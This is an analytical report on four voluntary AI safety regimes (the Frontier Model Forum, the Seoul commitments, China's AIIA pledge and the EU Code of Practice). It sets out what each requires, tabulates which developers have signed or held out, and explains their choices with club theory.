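# Which AI developers join voluntary safety regimes and which hold out

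## The four regimes and what joining each one means

A voluntary AI safety regime is a set of safety promises or a membership body that a developer may join or leave without breaking any law. Most companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have joined at least one of four such regimes. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body that works under government guidance, released its own safety commitments in December 2024. The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) in July 2025.

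Meta, the owner of Facebook, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both accepted the Seoul commitments. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists xAI as a signatory to only one of the Code's three chapters and does not list Meta. In this report, a signatory is a developer that the body running a regime lists as having accepted its text. A holdout is a developer that could join and has not, whether it refused publicly or said nothing. Signatures commit companies to very different things in different regimes, so any explanation of who joins and who holds out has to start with those commitments.

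### Why promises exist beside law

Part of the reason is that a parliament can bind companies only in its own market, and the developers of frontier models are mainly in the United States and China, whose governments had agreed on very little about AI when these regimes began. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites one understanding between them, that a human should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Companies can accept a common text without waiting for a treaty. Singer regards such promises as a minimum safeguard against the most serious risks and does not think they replace regulation.

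Voluntary promises can also shape later laws. In 2019 and 2020 AIIA working groups drew up recommendations and an industry pledge, and Singer traces China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes back to them. Some backers of the Seoul commitments hoped for the same. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), quotes Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, calling the commitments a foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". In the same release, Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize-winning computer scientist, welcomed them and added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

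In the EU, the law came first. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, states each duty in a few lines, and the Code sets out in more detail what would count as fulfilling it.

A common worry about voluntary promises is that companies can ignore them, and there was already an example by the time of the Seoul summit. At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let their systems be tested before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) relayed a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

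### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the oldest of the four and the only one that is an organisation with members. In the launch statement of 26 July 2023, Anthropic (2023) and its three co-founders gave it four aims: to advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with governments and others, and support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. The Forum has since dropped the last aim. Its *Our mission* page lists three mandates (best practices and standards, safety science, and information sharing) and a focus on severe dangers to the public, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks.

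Only developers at or near the frontier may join the Forum, which has loosened its definition of a frontier model since 2023. That year, a model had to exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, that definition fit a company only when it took the lead. The definition now covers any general-purpose model that outperforms all others widely deployed for at least twelve months, so a firm up to about a year behind the leader can qualify. The Forum says it set a generous threshold to bring in more participants. Admission also depends on a safety record and a readiness to contribute.

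Members of the Frontier Model Forum have few obligations. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, they commit to take part in workshops and activities and to help fund its safety work for at least three years. Applicants must show evidence of their safety practices to join, but membership adds no new rules about which models a company may build or release.

Nobody outside the industry checks on members. The Forum is a non-profit with the US tax status of a business association. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, answers to a board of representatives from the member firms, which also fund the Forum through their fees. The membership terms contain no penalty for a member whose safety work slackens and no procedure for expelling members. A company that left early would break its funding promise and lose its place in the information sharing. Losing that place may matter more than it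 sounds, since the Forum exists partly to let competitors tell each other about dangers they would not publish.

### The Seoul commitments

The UK and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, with sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records that more organisations were added on 7 February 2025. The full text, available in AGORA's public archive of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets no entry conditions, and the governments list a company once it agrees to the commitments.

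The promises apply only to frontier AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. IBM, Samsung and Naver signed alongside OpenAI and Google. A signatory whose models are well behind the leaders' has, for now, promised almost nothing about them apart from publishing a document.

The core of the text is a procedure that starts with the company assessing its model's risks across the whole life cycle, always before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should cover what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. It should also consider, as appropriate, test results from outsiders such as independent evaluators or the company's home government.

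Next the company sets thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. The text names no particular danger, but a developer might, for example, set a threshold at a model that could take an untrained person most of the way to a biological weapon. The developer has to explain how it arrived at the threshold, illustrate it with specific situations, take input from trusted actors, and monitor how close its models are to reaching it. It may define the threshold by capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which the model operates, but it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed it.

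All of this goes into a safety framework, a published document in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for, what level of risk it considers intolerable and what it will do if a risk reaches that level. The signatories promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. This was the only promise with a deadline, which made it the easiest for outsiders to verify.

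Companies also commit to describing in advance how they will keep risks within the thresholds, such as by changing how the model behaves or guarding its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. If a model reaches a threshold, they promise to continue "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". If no safeguard can bring the risk down far enough, they promise not to develop or deploy the model at all.

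That is a stronger promise than anything the Forum asks of its members, but the company both draws the line and judges whether the remaining risk falls below it. The opening paragraph also allows each company's approach to "evolve in the future" so long as the company gives its reasons in a public update. On a plain reading, a developer close to its own threshold could raise the threshold, explain why, and stay within the text. As a check on this, thresholds should rest on outside input and align with international agreements that the home government has joined, but both conditions are soft.

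In the remaining paragraphs, signatories agree to keep investing in their ability to do all of the above, assign people and resources to it, and report publicly on their progress, except where publication would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share what they withhold with trusted actors, including their governments. They also affirm a list of current good practices, such as red-teaming (having experts attack a model to find its weaknesses), rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and ways for people to recognise AI-generated images and sound.

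No one is responsible for checking compliance. Each company has to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in judging its framework and its adherence to it, so a company could comply by truthfully answering that they take no part. The text sets no penalty for a breach and no procedure for leaving. Any enforcement comes from publicity. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, said at the launch that he expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

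### The AIIA commitments

The AIIA is a consortium guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside that ministry, announced the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024. The English version, AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), lists seventeen Chinese companies as the "first companies to sign", including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and DeepSeek. Like the Seoul text, it contains no entry test.

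Singer argues that the Seoul text directly inspired this one, citing similar promises and sometimes identical wording. Compared clause by clause, the two do overlap a good deal, though unevenly.

Under Commitment I, a signatory appoints a leader for AI safety, creates specialist teams and manages risk throughout development and deployment. The Seoul signatories make a similar but vaguer promise to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources. Commitment I also has companies define "realistic safety risk baselines". These are the closest the Chinese text comes to thresholds, but it sets no consequences for a model that crosses one. The same clause covers safety measures for open-source projects, which the Seoul text leaves out. Singer notes that Chinese developers compete especially well in open-source models, so the addition has some practical significance.

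Under Commitment II, AIIA signatories test their models, including by red-teaming, before each release or update. The resemblance to the Seoul commitments is partly superficial. Seoul signatories look for severe and novel threats, such as a model that helps with a weapon. For large models, AIIA signatories concentrate on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, so bad medical advice falls squarely under their text. The AIIA clause also does not provide for independent evaluators.

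Two of the six Chinese commitments concern security. Commitment III covers data, including detecting attempts to poison training data, encrypting operational data, and protecting business secrets and user privacy. Commitment IV covers the hardware and software on which AI systems run, with regular penetration tests (simulated break-ins) and an emergency plan for incidents. Both go further than the Seoul commitments, whose signatories affirm investment in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards only to protect unreleased model weights. The AIIA text has no specific promise about weights. Perhaps this is because many of the strongest Chinese models are released with open weights, but Singer does not make that connection and the text contains no explanation.

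Under Commitment V, on transparency, signatories promise to tell the public what a model can do, where it is suitable and what its limits are, which closely follows the Seoul list of good practices. It omits the Seoul commitments to publish a safety framework by a deadline, give governments fuller information and explain how outsiders are involved. Under Commitment VI, signatories promise to research frontier risks, including bias and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. The Seoul commitments also include research, but on societal risks, and they don't mention agents or robots.

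The AIIA text has more on data, infrastructure and open source, while the Seoul text has the thresholds of intolerable risk and the promise to stop. Singer offers the reasonable guess that Chinese officials saw red lines as too restrictive when the government wanted to signal support for AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. Zhipu's signing of the Seoul text seven months before the AIIA text shows that Chinese companies do not refuse red lines as a rule.

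"Convergence" therefore seems right for testing and disclosure and too strong for the promise that sets Seoul apart.

The pledge's text provides for as little checking as the Seoul commitments do. The preamble makes the companies "subject to the oversight of all stakeholders" but names no overseer, and the text doesn't address breach or withdrawal. However, Singer points out that industry initiatives in China usually align with government priorities and that the ministry's backing gives the promises particular weight. A Chinese company would probably be more reluctant to drop this pledge than an American company would be to drop the Seoul commitments, although so far there is no example of the ministry acting on a broken promise to support this.

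### The EU Code and the law behind it

The Code is the only one of the four regimes backed by a binding law, the AI Act. The Act applies to every provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether or not the provider has signed the Code. A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks and that others can build into many products.

Article 53 of the Act, which the European Commission reproduces on its *Article 53* page, gives all these providers four main duties. They must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk, the Act's term for the dangers of the most advanced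 models.

Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from cyberattack (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). The law presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall into this group. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years unless the Commission updated it (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*).

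The Code is one way for a company to show that it has met these duties. Its legal basis is Article 56 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), which instructs the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to encourage codes of practice. According to the European Commission, the AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts, who led the drafting through three rounds of consultation with more than 1,400 participants. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for a code, but the final text appeared on 10 July, three weeks before the duties took effect. Any current or prospective provider may join at any time by submitting a form signed by someone with authority to bind the company.

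The Code contains twelve commitments, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The Transparency and Copyright chapters have one each and serve Article 53, while the Safety and Security chapter has ten and serves Article 55. Each commitment is divided into measures, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts forty in all. Transparency has three, Copyright has five, and Safety and Security has thirty-two.

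AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) contains one commitment, which is to document the model. A signatory may use a standard form, keeps old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, and normally has 14 days to answer requests from companies that build on the model. The copyright chapter, which the Future of Life Institute also publishes, commits signatories to adopt, update and carry out a copyright policy. They must stay out of paywalled material when they collect web pages for training, obey the robots.txt files that site owners use to tell crawlers to keep away, take technical steps against infringing outputs, and deal with complaints from rightsholders. The public summary of training content is not part of the Code and uses a separate template from the AI Office.

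The ten safety commitments cover a safety framework, the identification and analysis of risks, safeguards, security, reports on each model, internal responsibilities, incident reporting and record-keeping. The middle of the list resembles the Seoul text. For each systemic risk, signatories define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They add a safety margin in case their tests or safeguards fall short. They go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. Otherwise they hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, strengthen the safeguards and assess the risks again.

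Companies still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, as they do under Seoul. They set their criteria beforehand. A signatory may later update its framework, but it must log what changed and why, and send the new version, unredacted, to the AI Office within five business days. Analysts at CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, regard the timing as critical because they say providers cannot loosen their criteria when a release decision is near, which slightly overstates the restriction.

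The Code requires much more regular outside scrutiny than the Seoul commitments do. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. After release, they give independent evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the ground rules and publish their findings.

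The European Commission can fine a signatory for breaking the Act but not for breaking the Code itself, which it says "does not impose obligations". The Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a provider that infringes the rules deliberately or through negligence, withholds information or refuses access for an evaluation. When setting the amount, the Commission must take account of commitments the provider made under a code, but the article does not specify whether signing counts in the provider's favour. The AI Office promised that for the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented all their commitments as acting in good faith. The power to fine began on 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

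Following the Code is not conclusive proof that a company meets its legal duties, and following the copyright chapter does not settle whether it has obeyed copyright law. Signing gives a company a simpler way to demonstrate compliance, and the AI Office focuses its monitoring on whether the company follows the Code. A signatory may opt out of a chapter, but it then loses these benefits for the subjects that chapter covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), it may also withdraw at any time. A company that leaves or never joins has to show by other adequate means that it meets the same legal duties, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the Code, and it may face more requests for information. When the Code changes, signatories decide again whether to sign the new version.

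| Regime | Convener | Legal weight | Content | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (July 2023) | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | None; a private association with terms of membership | Joint research, best practices, information sharing; three years' funding | Evidence at admission; a board of member firms |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | UK and South Korean governments | None; a public promise | Risk assessment, thresholds, a published safety framework, a promise to stop | No checking body; public reporting by each company |
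| AIIA commitments (December 2024) | AIIA and CAICT, under China's industry ministry | None in form; ministry backing | Safety teams, testing, data and infrastructure security, transparency, research | No named checking body |
| EU Code (July 2025) | European Commission, through the AI Office | Voluntary, as a way to show compliance with the binding AI Act | Twelve commitments: one on transparency, one on copyright, ten on safety and security | AI Office; fines for breaches of the Act |

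## Which developers have joined each regime and which have not

Each regime has a published list of participants. The table below compares those lists for eighteen developers, including ten American companies, six Chinese ones, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. The month given after a "yes" is when the developer first appeared on the list, and the month given after a "no" is the date of the latest list without its name.

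| Developer | Seoul commitments | Frontier Model Forum | AIIA commitments | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes, May 2024 | Yes, May 2024 | No, Dec 2024 | Yes, Aug 2025 |
| Anthropic | Yes, May 2024 | Yes, July 2023 | No, Dec 2024 | Yes, Aug 2025 |
| Google | Yes, May 2024 | Yes, July 2023 | No, Dec 2024 | Yes, Aug 2025 |
| Microsoft | Yes, May 2024 | Yes, July 2023 | No, Dec 2024 | Yes, Aug 2025 |
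| OpenAI | Yes, May 2024 | Yes, July 2023 | No, Dec 2024 | Yes, Aug 2025 |
| Meta | Yes, May 2024 | Yes, May 2024 | No, Dec 2024 | No, Sept 2026 |
| xAI | Yes, May 2024 | No, June 2025 | No, Dec 2024 | Safety and Security chapter only, Aug 2025 |
| IBM | Yes, May 2024 | No, June 2025 | No, Dec 2024 | Yes, Aug 2025 |
| Cohere | Yes, May 2024 | No, June 2025 | No, Dec 2024 | Yes, Aug 2025 |
| Mistral | Yes, May 2024 | No, June 2025 | No, Dec 2024 | Yes, Aug 2025 |
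| Nvidia | Yes, Feb 2025 | No, June 2025 | No, Dec 2024 | No, Sept 2026 |
| Apple | No, Feb 2025 | No, June 2025 | No, Dec 2024 | No, Sept 2026 |
| Zhipu | Yes, May 2024 | No, June 2025 | Yes, Dec 2024 | No, Sept 2026 |
| MiniMax | Yes, Feb 2025 | No, June 2025 | Yes, Dec 2024 | No, Sept 2026 |
| Alibaba | No, Feb 2025 | No, June 2025 | Yes, Dec 2024 | No, Sept 2026 |
| Baidu | No, Feb 2025 | No, June 2025 | Yes, Dec 2024 | No, Sept 2026 |
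| DeepSeek | No, Feb 2025 | No, June 2025 | Yes, Dec 2024 | No, Sept 2026 |
| Tencent | No, Feb 2025 | No, June 2025 | Yes, Dec 2024 | No, Sept 2026 |

No developer has joined all four regimes. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have each joined three: the Seoul commitments, the Forum and the Code. Meta has joined the first two but has not signed the Code. Apple has joined none of the four.

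Chinese and Western developers have mostly joined different regimes. No major Chinese developer has signed the Code or joined the Forum, and no company from outside China has signed the AIIA commitments. Only the Seoul commitments have signatories from both groups. The Chinese signatories are Zhipu, MiniMax and a smaller company, 01.AI, all of which also signed the AIIA commitments. The remaining fourteen AIIA signatories have joined none of the other regimes.

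Only eight of the twenty organisations that joined the Seoul commitments have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed part of it. None of the Code's other thirteen full signatories joined the Seoul commitments, and most of them are smaller European firms, such as Germany's Aleph Alpha.

The table leaves out three pledges that overlapping groups of Western developers signed in the last months of 2026. They are a White House commitment (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), the French president's Paris Call (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*), and Britain's Dumfries House Principles (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

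### The lists for Seoul, the Forum and the AIIA

In May 2024 the UK government named sixteen organisations that had accepted the Seoul commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are based in Abu Dhabi. Zhipu was the only Chinese company.

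The UK government added names once, on 7 February 2025. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, which brought the total to twenty. Magic, a Californian company, wants to reach artificial general intelligence by automating research and coding, and 01.AI specialises in open-source language models.

The four newcomers joined on a Friday, and signatories had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened the following Monday. The original signatories had almost nine months to write one, so a late framework from a newcomer means less than a late one from a company that signed in Seoul.

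The Frontier Model Forum's membership has changed only once since its four founders launched it, when Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul announcement. In June 2025 the forum still listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as its members.

The Frontier Model Forum appears to have added no members since Amazon and Meta. Its *Publications* page, which carries news back to 2023, had no later announcement of a new member when last checked in September 2026. In June 2026 Meserole, the Forum's director, testified before a US House subcommittee. Legis1, a site that follows Congress, named Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the firms Meserole represented. The Forum could have admitted someone without an announcement, but that seems unlikely for a body that publicises its grants and briefing papers. Its looser definition of a frontier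 model, meant to bring in more participants, therefore seems to have brought in two at most.

The seventeen AIIA signatories are harder to identify, because the companies signed under their legal names and the English translation is unofficial. In the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), DeepSeek appears as "Beijing DeepQuest", MiniMax as Shanghai Xiyu Technology and 01.AI as "Beijing Zero One Everything". ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. The other signatories include many companies that are not primarily model developers, such as the telephone operators China Mobile and China Telecom, the security company 360, and SenseTime and Megvii, which became known for face recognition.

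The AIIA calls these seventeen the first companies to sign, which suggests it expected more. The list would not include any company that joined after December 2024, but this matters little for the eighteen developers in the table, since all six Chinese ones had already signed.

### How the Code's list has changed

The Code's list of signatories has changed more than the others, and the Commission has updated it several times. On 17 July 2025, the AI Office asked providers to sign and promised a public list for 1 August (European Commission, *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*). Kroet reported the result on 1 August in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The Commission's 4 August page lists 26 companies that accepted the whole text and notes separately that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

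The European Commission asked providers with a model already on the market to sign by 1 August but set no deadline. Kroet overstated this by writing that they needed to sign before that date.

| Date of list | Full signatories | New since the previous list | Gone since the previous list |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 26 | | |
| April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA, re-inventa | Re-AuditIA |
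| 1 August 2026 | 21 | AI Studio Delta | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa, Virtuo Turing |
| September 2026 | 21 | None | None |

The growth came early. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on EU digital rules, counted 29 signatories on 3 February 2026, which fits the 28 full signatories on the European Commission's April list plus xAI. The day before, the AI Office had set up a taskforce of signatories, which it chairs, to help them apply the Code consistently. The new signatories by then included Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, and LINAGORA, a French open-source software company. Re-AuditIA disappeared and re-inventa appeared between the same two lists. They may be one company under two names, but the Commission does not say so.

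The large drop came between April and 1 August 2026, when eight companies came off the European Commission's list and one was added. The list had the same 21 names on 1 August and in September.

The Commission gives no reason for any of the departures. On its page, it notes only that it updates the list as it confirms signatures. A company may have withdrawn, which signatories can do at any time, or it may have closed or changed its name. It may have asked the Commission to stop listing it, since the Commission names only signatories that agree to appear. The AI Office may also have removed firms that turned out not to provide general-purpose models.

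A company without a general-purpose model on the EU market had little to gain from signing the Code, but some of the eight may have signed because they expected to build a model and then did not. This is a guess, though it fits the type of company that left better than the idea that they were trying to avoid fines. The names disappeared just before the power to fine began on 2 August 2026, but leaving the Code would not shield a provider from fines, because it would still have the same duties under the AI Act.

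The Code lost more than a quarter of its full signatories in a few months, but none of the developers that its safety chapter mainly concerns. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were on the first list and still on the European Commission's list in September 2026, as was xAI, which signed only one chapter. None of the large developers missing from the first list joined in that time.

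In the other regimes too, a developer that did not join at the start has usually not joined since. The eighteen developers in the table have joined regimes 34 times in total, counting xAI's single chapter, and 30 of those were at launch. The exceptions are Amazon and Meta, which joined the Forum later, and Nvidia and MiniMax, which joined the Seoul commitments later.

### Four kinds of absence

A company missing from a regime is a holdout only if it could have joined and either refused publicly or said nothing. Other companies may be missing because they fail an entry test, were never invited, or have no model to which the regime's promises would apply.

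A company can be absent from two regimes for different reasons, so the next table sorts each absence separately.

| Regime | Refused in public | Silent | Not eligible or not invited | No relevant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | None | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Tencent | None known | Apple |
| Frontier Model Forum | None | xAI | Alibaba, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, DeepSeek, IBM, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia, Tencent, Zhipu | None |
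| AIIA commitments | None | None | All twelve non-Chinese developers | None |
| EU Code | Meta; xAI for two of the three chapters | Alibaba, Apple, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Nvidia, Tencent, Zhipu | None | None |

Some of these placements are much firmer than others.

The twelve absences from the AIIA regime are the easiest to classify. Its text has no rule about nationality, but the alliance is a Chinese industry body under a Chinese ministry, all seventeen signatories are Chinese, and there is no sign that anyone invited a foreign company. So it would be wrong to call Google or Mistral a holdout.

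The Forum chooses its members. An applicant must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must have publicly acknowledged that such models pose risks to public safety and society, and have published its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It also needs a review process that can delay or suspend a release, and evidence that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations. The Forum's public pages do not record who has applied or been rejected, so it is hard to tell from outside whether an absent company was turned down or never applied.

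By these criteria, xAI is the developer most likely to be staying out of the Forum by choice. It builds models near the frontier, and at the Seoul summit it promised to publish a safety framework, which would meet the Forum's requirement for published guidelines. Neither xAI nor the Forum has publicly explained why xAI is not a member.

IBM, Cohere, Apple and Nvidia probably fail the capability test, which allows a lag of about a year. Mistral is a closer case. The Chinese developers are the least certain entries in that column. Legis1 reports that a witness at the June 2026 hearing acknowledged that open-weight models trailed the frontier by only a few months. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, so some of them could meet the capability test, but it is less clear whether they would meet the safety criteria. Zhipu and MiniMax have promised a safety framework at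 Seoul, while Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Tencent have not. The membership criteria do not exclude Chinese companies as such.

**Seoul.** The governments set no entry conditions, and nobody has published a list of the companies they approached. The UK's technology ministry did not respond when MLex asked for comment on the February 2025 additions. It is therefore difficult to tell whether a company that has not joined was never invited or was invited and did not respond.

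Alibaba and Tencent more likely stayed silent than went uninvited. Both have money in Zhipu and MiniMax, which signed, so they almost certainly knew about the commitments. Zhipu signed on the first day, which also shows that the organisers were willing to include Chinese companies. The case is weaker for Baidu, which has no such link. DeepSeek was little known outside the field when the list opened in May 2024, so an invitation then would have been a surprise. Everyone involved had heard of DeepSeek by February 2025, after its app sent Nvidia's share price down, but it did not join that month when the UK government added four names and Nvidia signed.

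Absences from the Code are the most informative, because the AI Office invited every provider of a general-purpose model.

Of the eighteen developers, only Meta has publicly refused a whole regime. It announced before the first list appeared that it would not sign, saying that the Code restricts innovation. In 2026, however, the European Commission named Meta among the signatories of a separate code on AI-generated content, along with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google also criticized the Code but agreed to sign it. Kroet quoted the blog post announcing that decision, in which Kent Walker, the president of global affairs at Google's parent company, warned that the AI Act and the Code risked slowing down AI in Europe.

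xAI's position is a mixture. It accepted the Safety and Security chapter and turned down the other two, saying publicly that the rest of the Code would harm innovation.

The remaining eight have not signed, and none is known to have given a reason. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* identified Meta and the Chinese developers as the notable gaps in the Code's coverage. The Commission lists only signatories that agree to be listed, so any of the eight could in principle have signed without appearing. This probably describes none of them, because it is hard to see why a company would want the benefits of signing but not the credit.

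Most of these eight companies cannot cite a lack of relevant models as a reason for not joining the Code. Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, but it also publishes a family of open language models called Nemotron. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu release model weights that anyone in Europe can download. Tencent has the strongest reason of the eight, because the licence for Hunyuan-Large, a language model it released in November 2024, excludes the European Union from the territory where people may use it. A provider that keeps its models out of the EU has no duties there and does not need the Code. But that licence covers one model and is weak evidence about the rest of Tencent's products, so "silent" is still the safer label.

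Apple is absent from all four regimes, for different reasons. The AIIA had no cause to approach it, and Apple's models are unlikely to pass the Forum's test. Apple builds its models mainly to run features on its own devices, and they fall short of the frontier models that the Seoul promises cover. That alone is a weak explanation, because IBM and Samsung were in a similar position and signed at Seoul. The Code applies more clearly to Apple, since two of its chapters are meant for ordinary general-purpose models as well as the most powerful ones, and Apple sells phones in Europe with its own language models on them. Apple does not oppose voluntary promises in general, since in July 2024, two months after the Seoul summit, it signed the safety commitments that the Biden White House had put to other American developers the year before.

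## The view that developers join when signing pays

In May 2024 Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum and accepted the Seoul commitments on consecutive days. Fourteen months later it refused to sign the Code. One explanation for all three decisions, which doesn't assume that Meta's attitude to safety changed, is that a developer signs when it expects the benefits to outweigh the burden of complying. The Seoul commitments required Meta to publish a document and set its own thresholds. The Code would have required it to report to a regulator on each of its most advanced models, give outside evaluators access, and adopt a copyright policy with prescribed contents.

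### Voluntary programmes as clubs

Political scientists developed this view by studying environmental programmes, which governments and industry bodies have run for decades. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) treats such a programme as a club, an idea taken from the economist James Buchanan. A club good is something that many members can enjoy at once and that the club can keep from everyone else, like a golf course. Members of a voluntary programme mostly do costly things that benefit the public rather than paying the sponsor, and in return they get something outsiders lack.

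The benefit reserved for members is usually a reputation. Potoski and Prakash give the example of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Setting up the required system and hiring an outside auditor cost $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility at the time. A company could have made the same improvements without joining, but it would have had no certificate to show customers, neighbours and regulators, who can't easily see how a factory runs. Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities and estimated that certified ones spent less time in breach of regulations than they would have outside the programme, so the certificate seems to have motivated some real effort.

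The parallel with AI is fairly close. A bank that buys access to a language model can't check how the developer tested it, but a signature is at least some evidence.

Strict rules make a club's name more valuable, but they deter companies that would gain less from joining than they would give up to comply. If every company joins, membership distinguishes none of them. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash 2013) describes this as a trade-off that every sponsor has to settle. The Seoul commitments are at the less demanding end. Twenty companies accepted them, including some whose models were well behind the frontier, so outsiders can infer little about a company from its signature. Only eight of the twenty went on to sign the whole Code. The theory predicts such a drop when the requirements become more demanding, although some of the other twelve may have had little AI business in Europe.

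Governments can offer members lighter regulation as well as a good reputation. Yet in *Government Clubs*, Nash found that the official programmes with the largest regulatory rewards tended to have the fewest members. Nash attributes this to how agencies design them. Presumably an agency that gives up some of its leverage asks for a lot in exchange. The Code is a programme of this kind, so its short list of signatories isn't evidence that its rewards are worthless.

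In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski argue that firms decide according to the benefits and costs they perceive. That is surely true, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because any refusal can be explained by saying the company must have seen a higher cost. The theory explains a decision only if the benefits and costs can be identified separately from it. The Code is the best place to try this, because the European Commission has written down many of its benefits and costs.

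### What the Code offers and what it costs

The AI Act binds a provider whether or not it signs the Code, so much of the cost of obeying the law is the same either way. A developer signs when A + G is greater than C, where C is the cost of following the Code, A is the cost of satisfying the AI Office some other way, and G is the value of anything else a signature brings, such as goodwill with customers. Both C and A include the risk of a fine. The Commission can make signing more likely by raising A, and its published rules do that.

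The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) came out eight days after the Code and describe both routes. The AI Office concentrates on whether a signatory follows the Code, so the company knows in advance what the office will look at. In the first year, the Commission offered to work closely with signatories in particular so that their models could stay on the market without delays. Signatories now also have the taskforce, where they can at least be heard on how to apply the Code.

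A company outside the Code has more to do:

1. It must report the measures it has taken to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page lists these reports among the documents that providers file through a secure EU platform.
2. It must explain how those measures meet its legal duties. The European Commission (2025) suggests a gap analysis, in which the company sets its own measures beside the Code's and accounts for the differences.
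3. It may then face more requests for information, and more requests for access so that the AI Office can evaluate its models, at any point in a model's life. The Commission's reason is that it will know less about how the company complies, and will need details such as how the company has modified a model since release.

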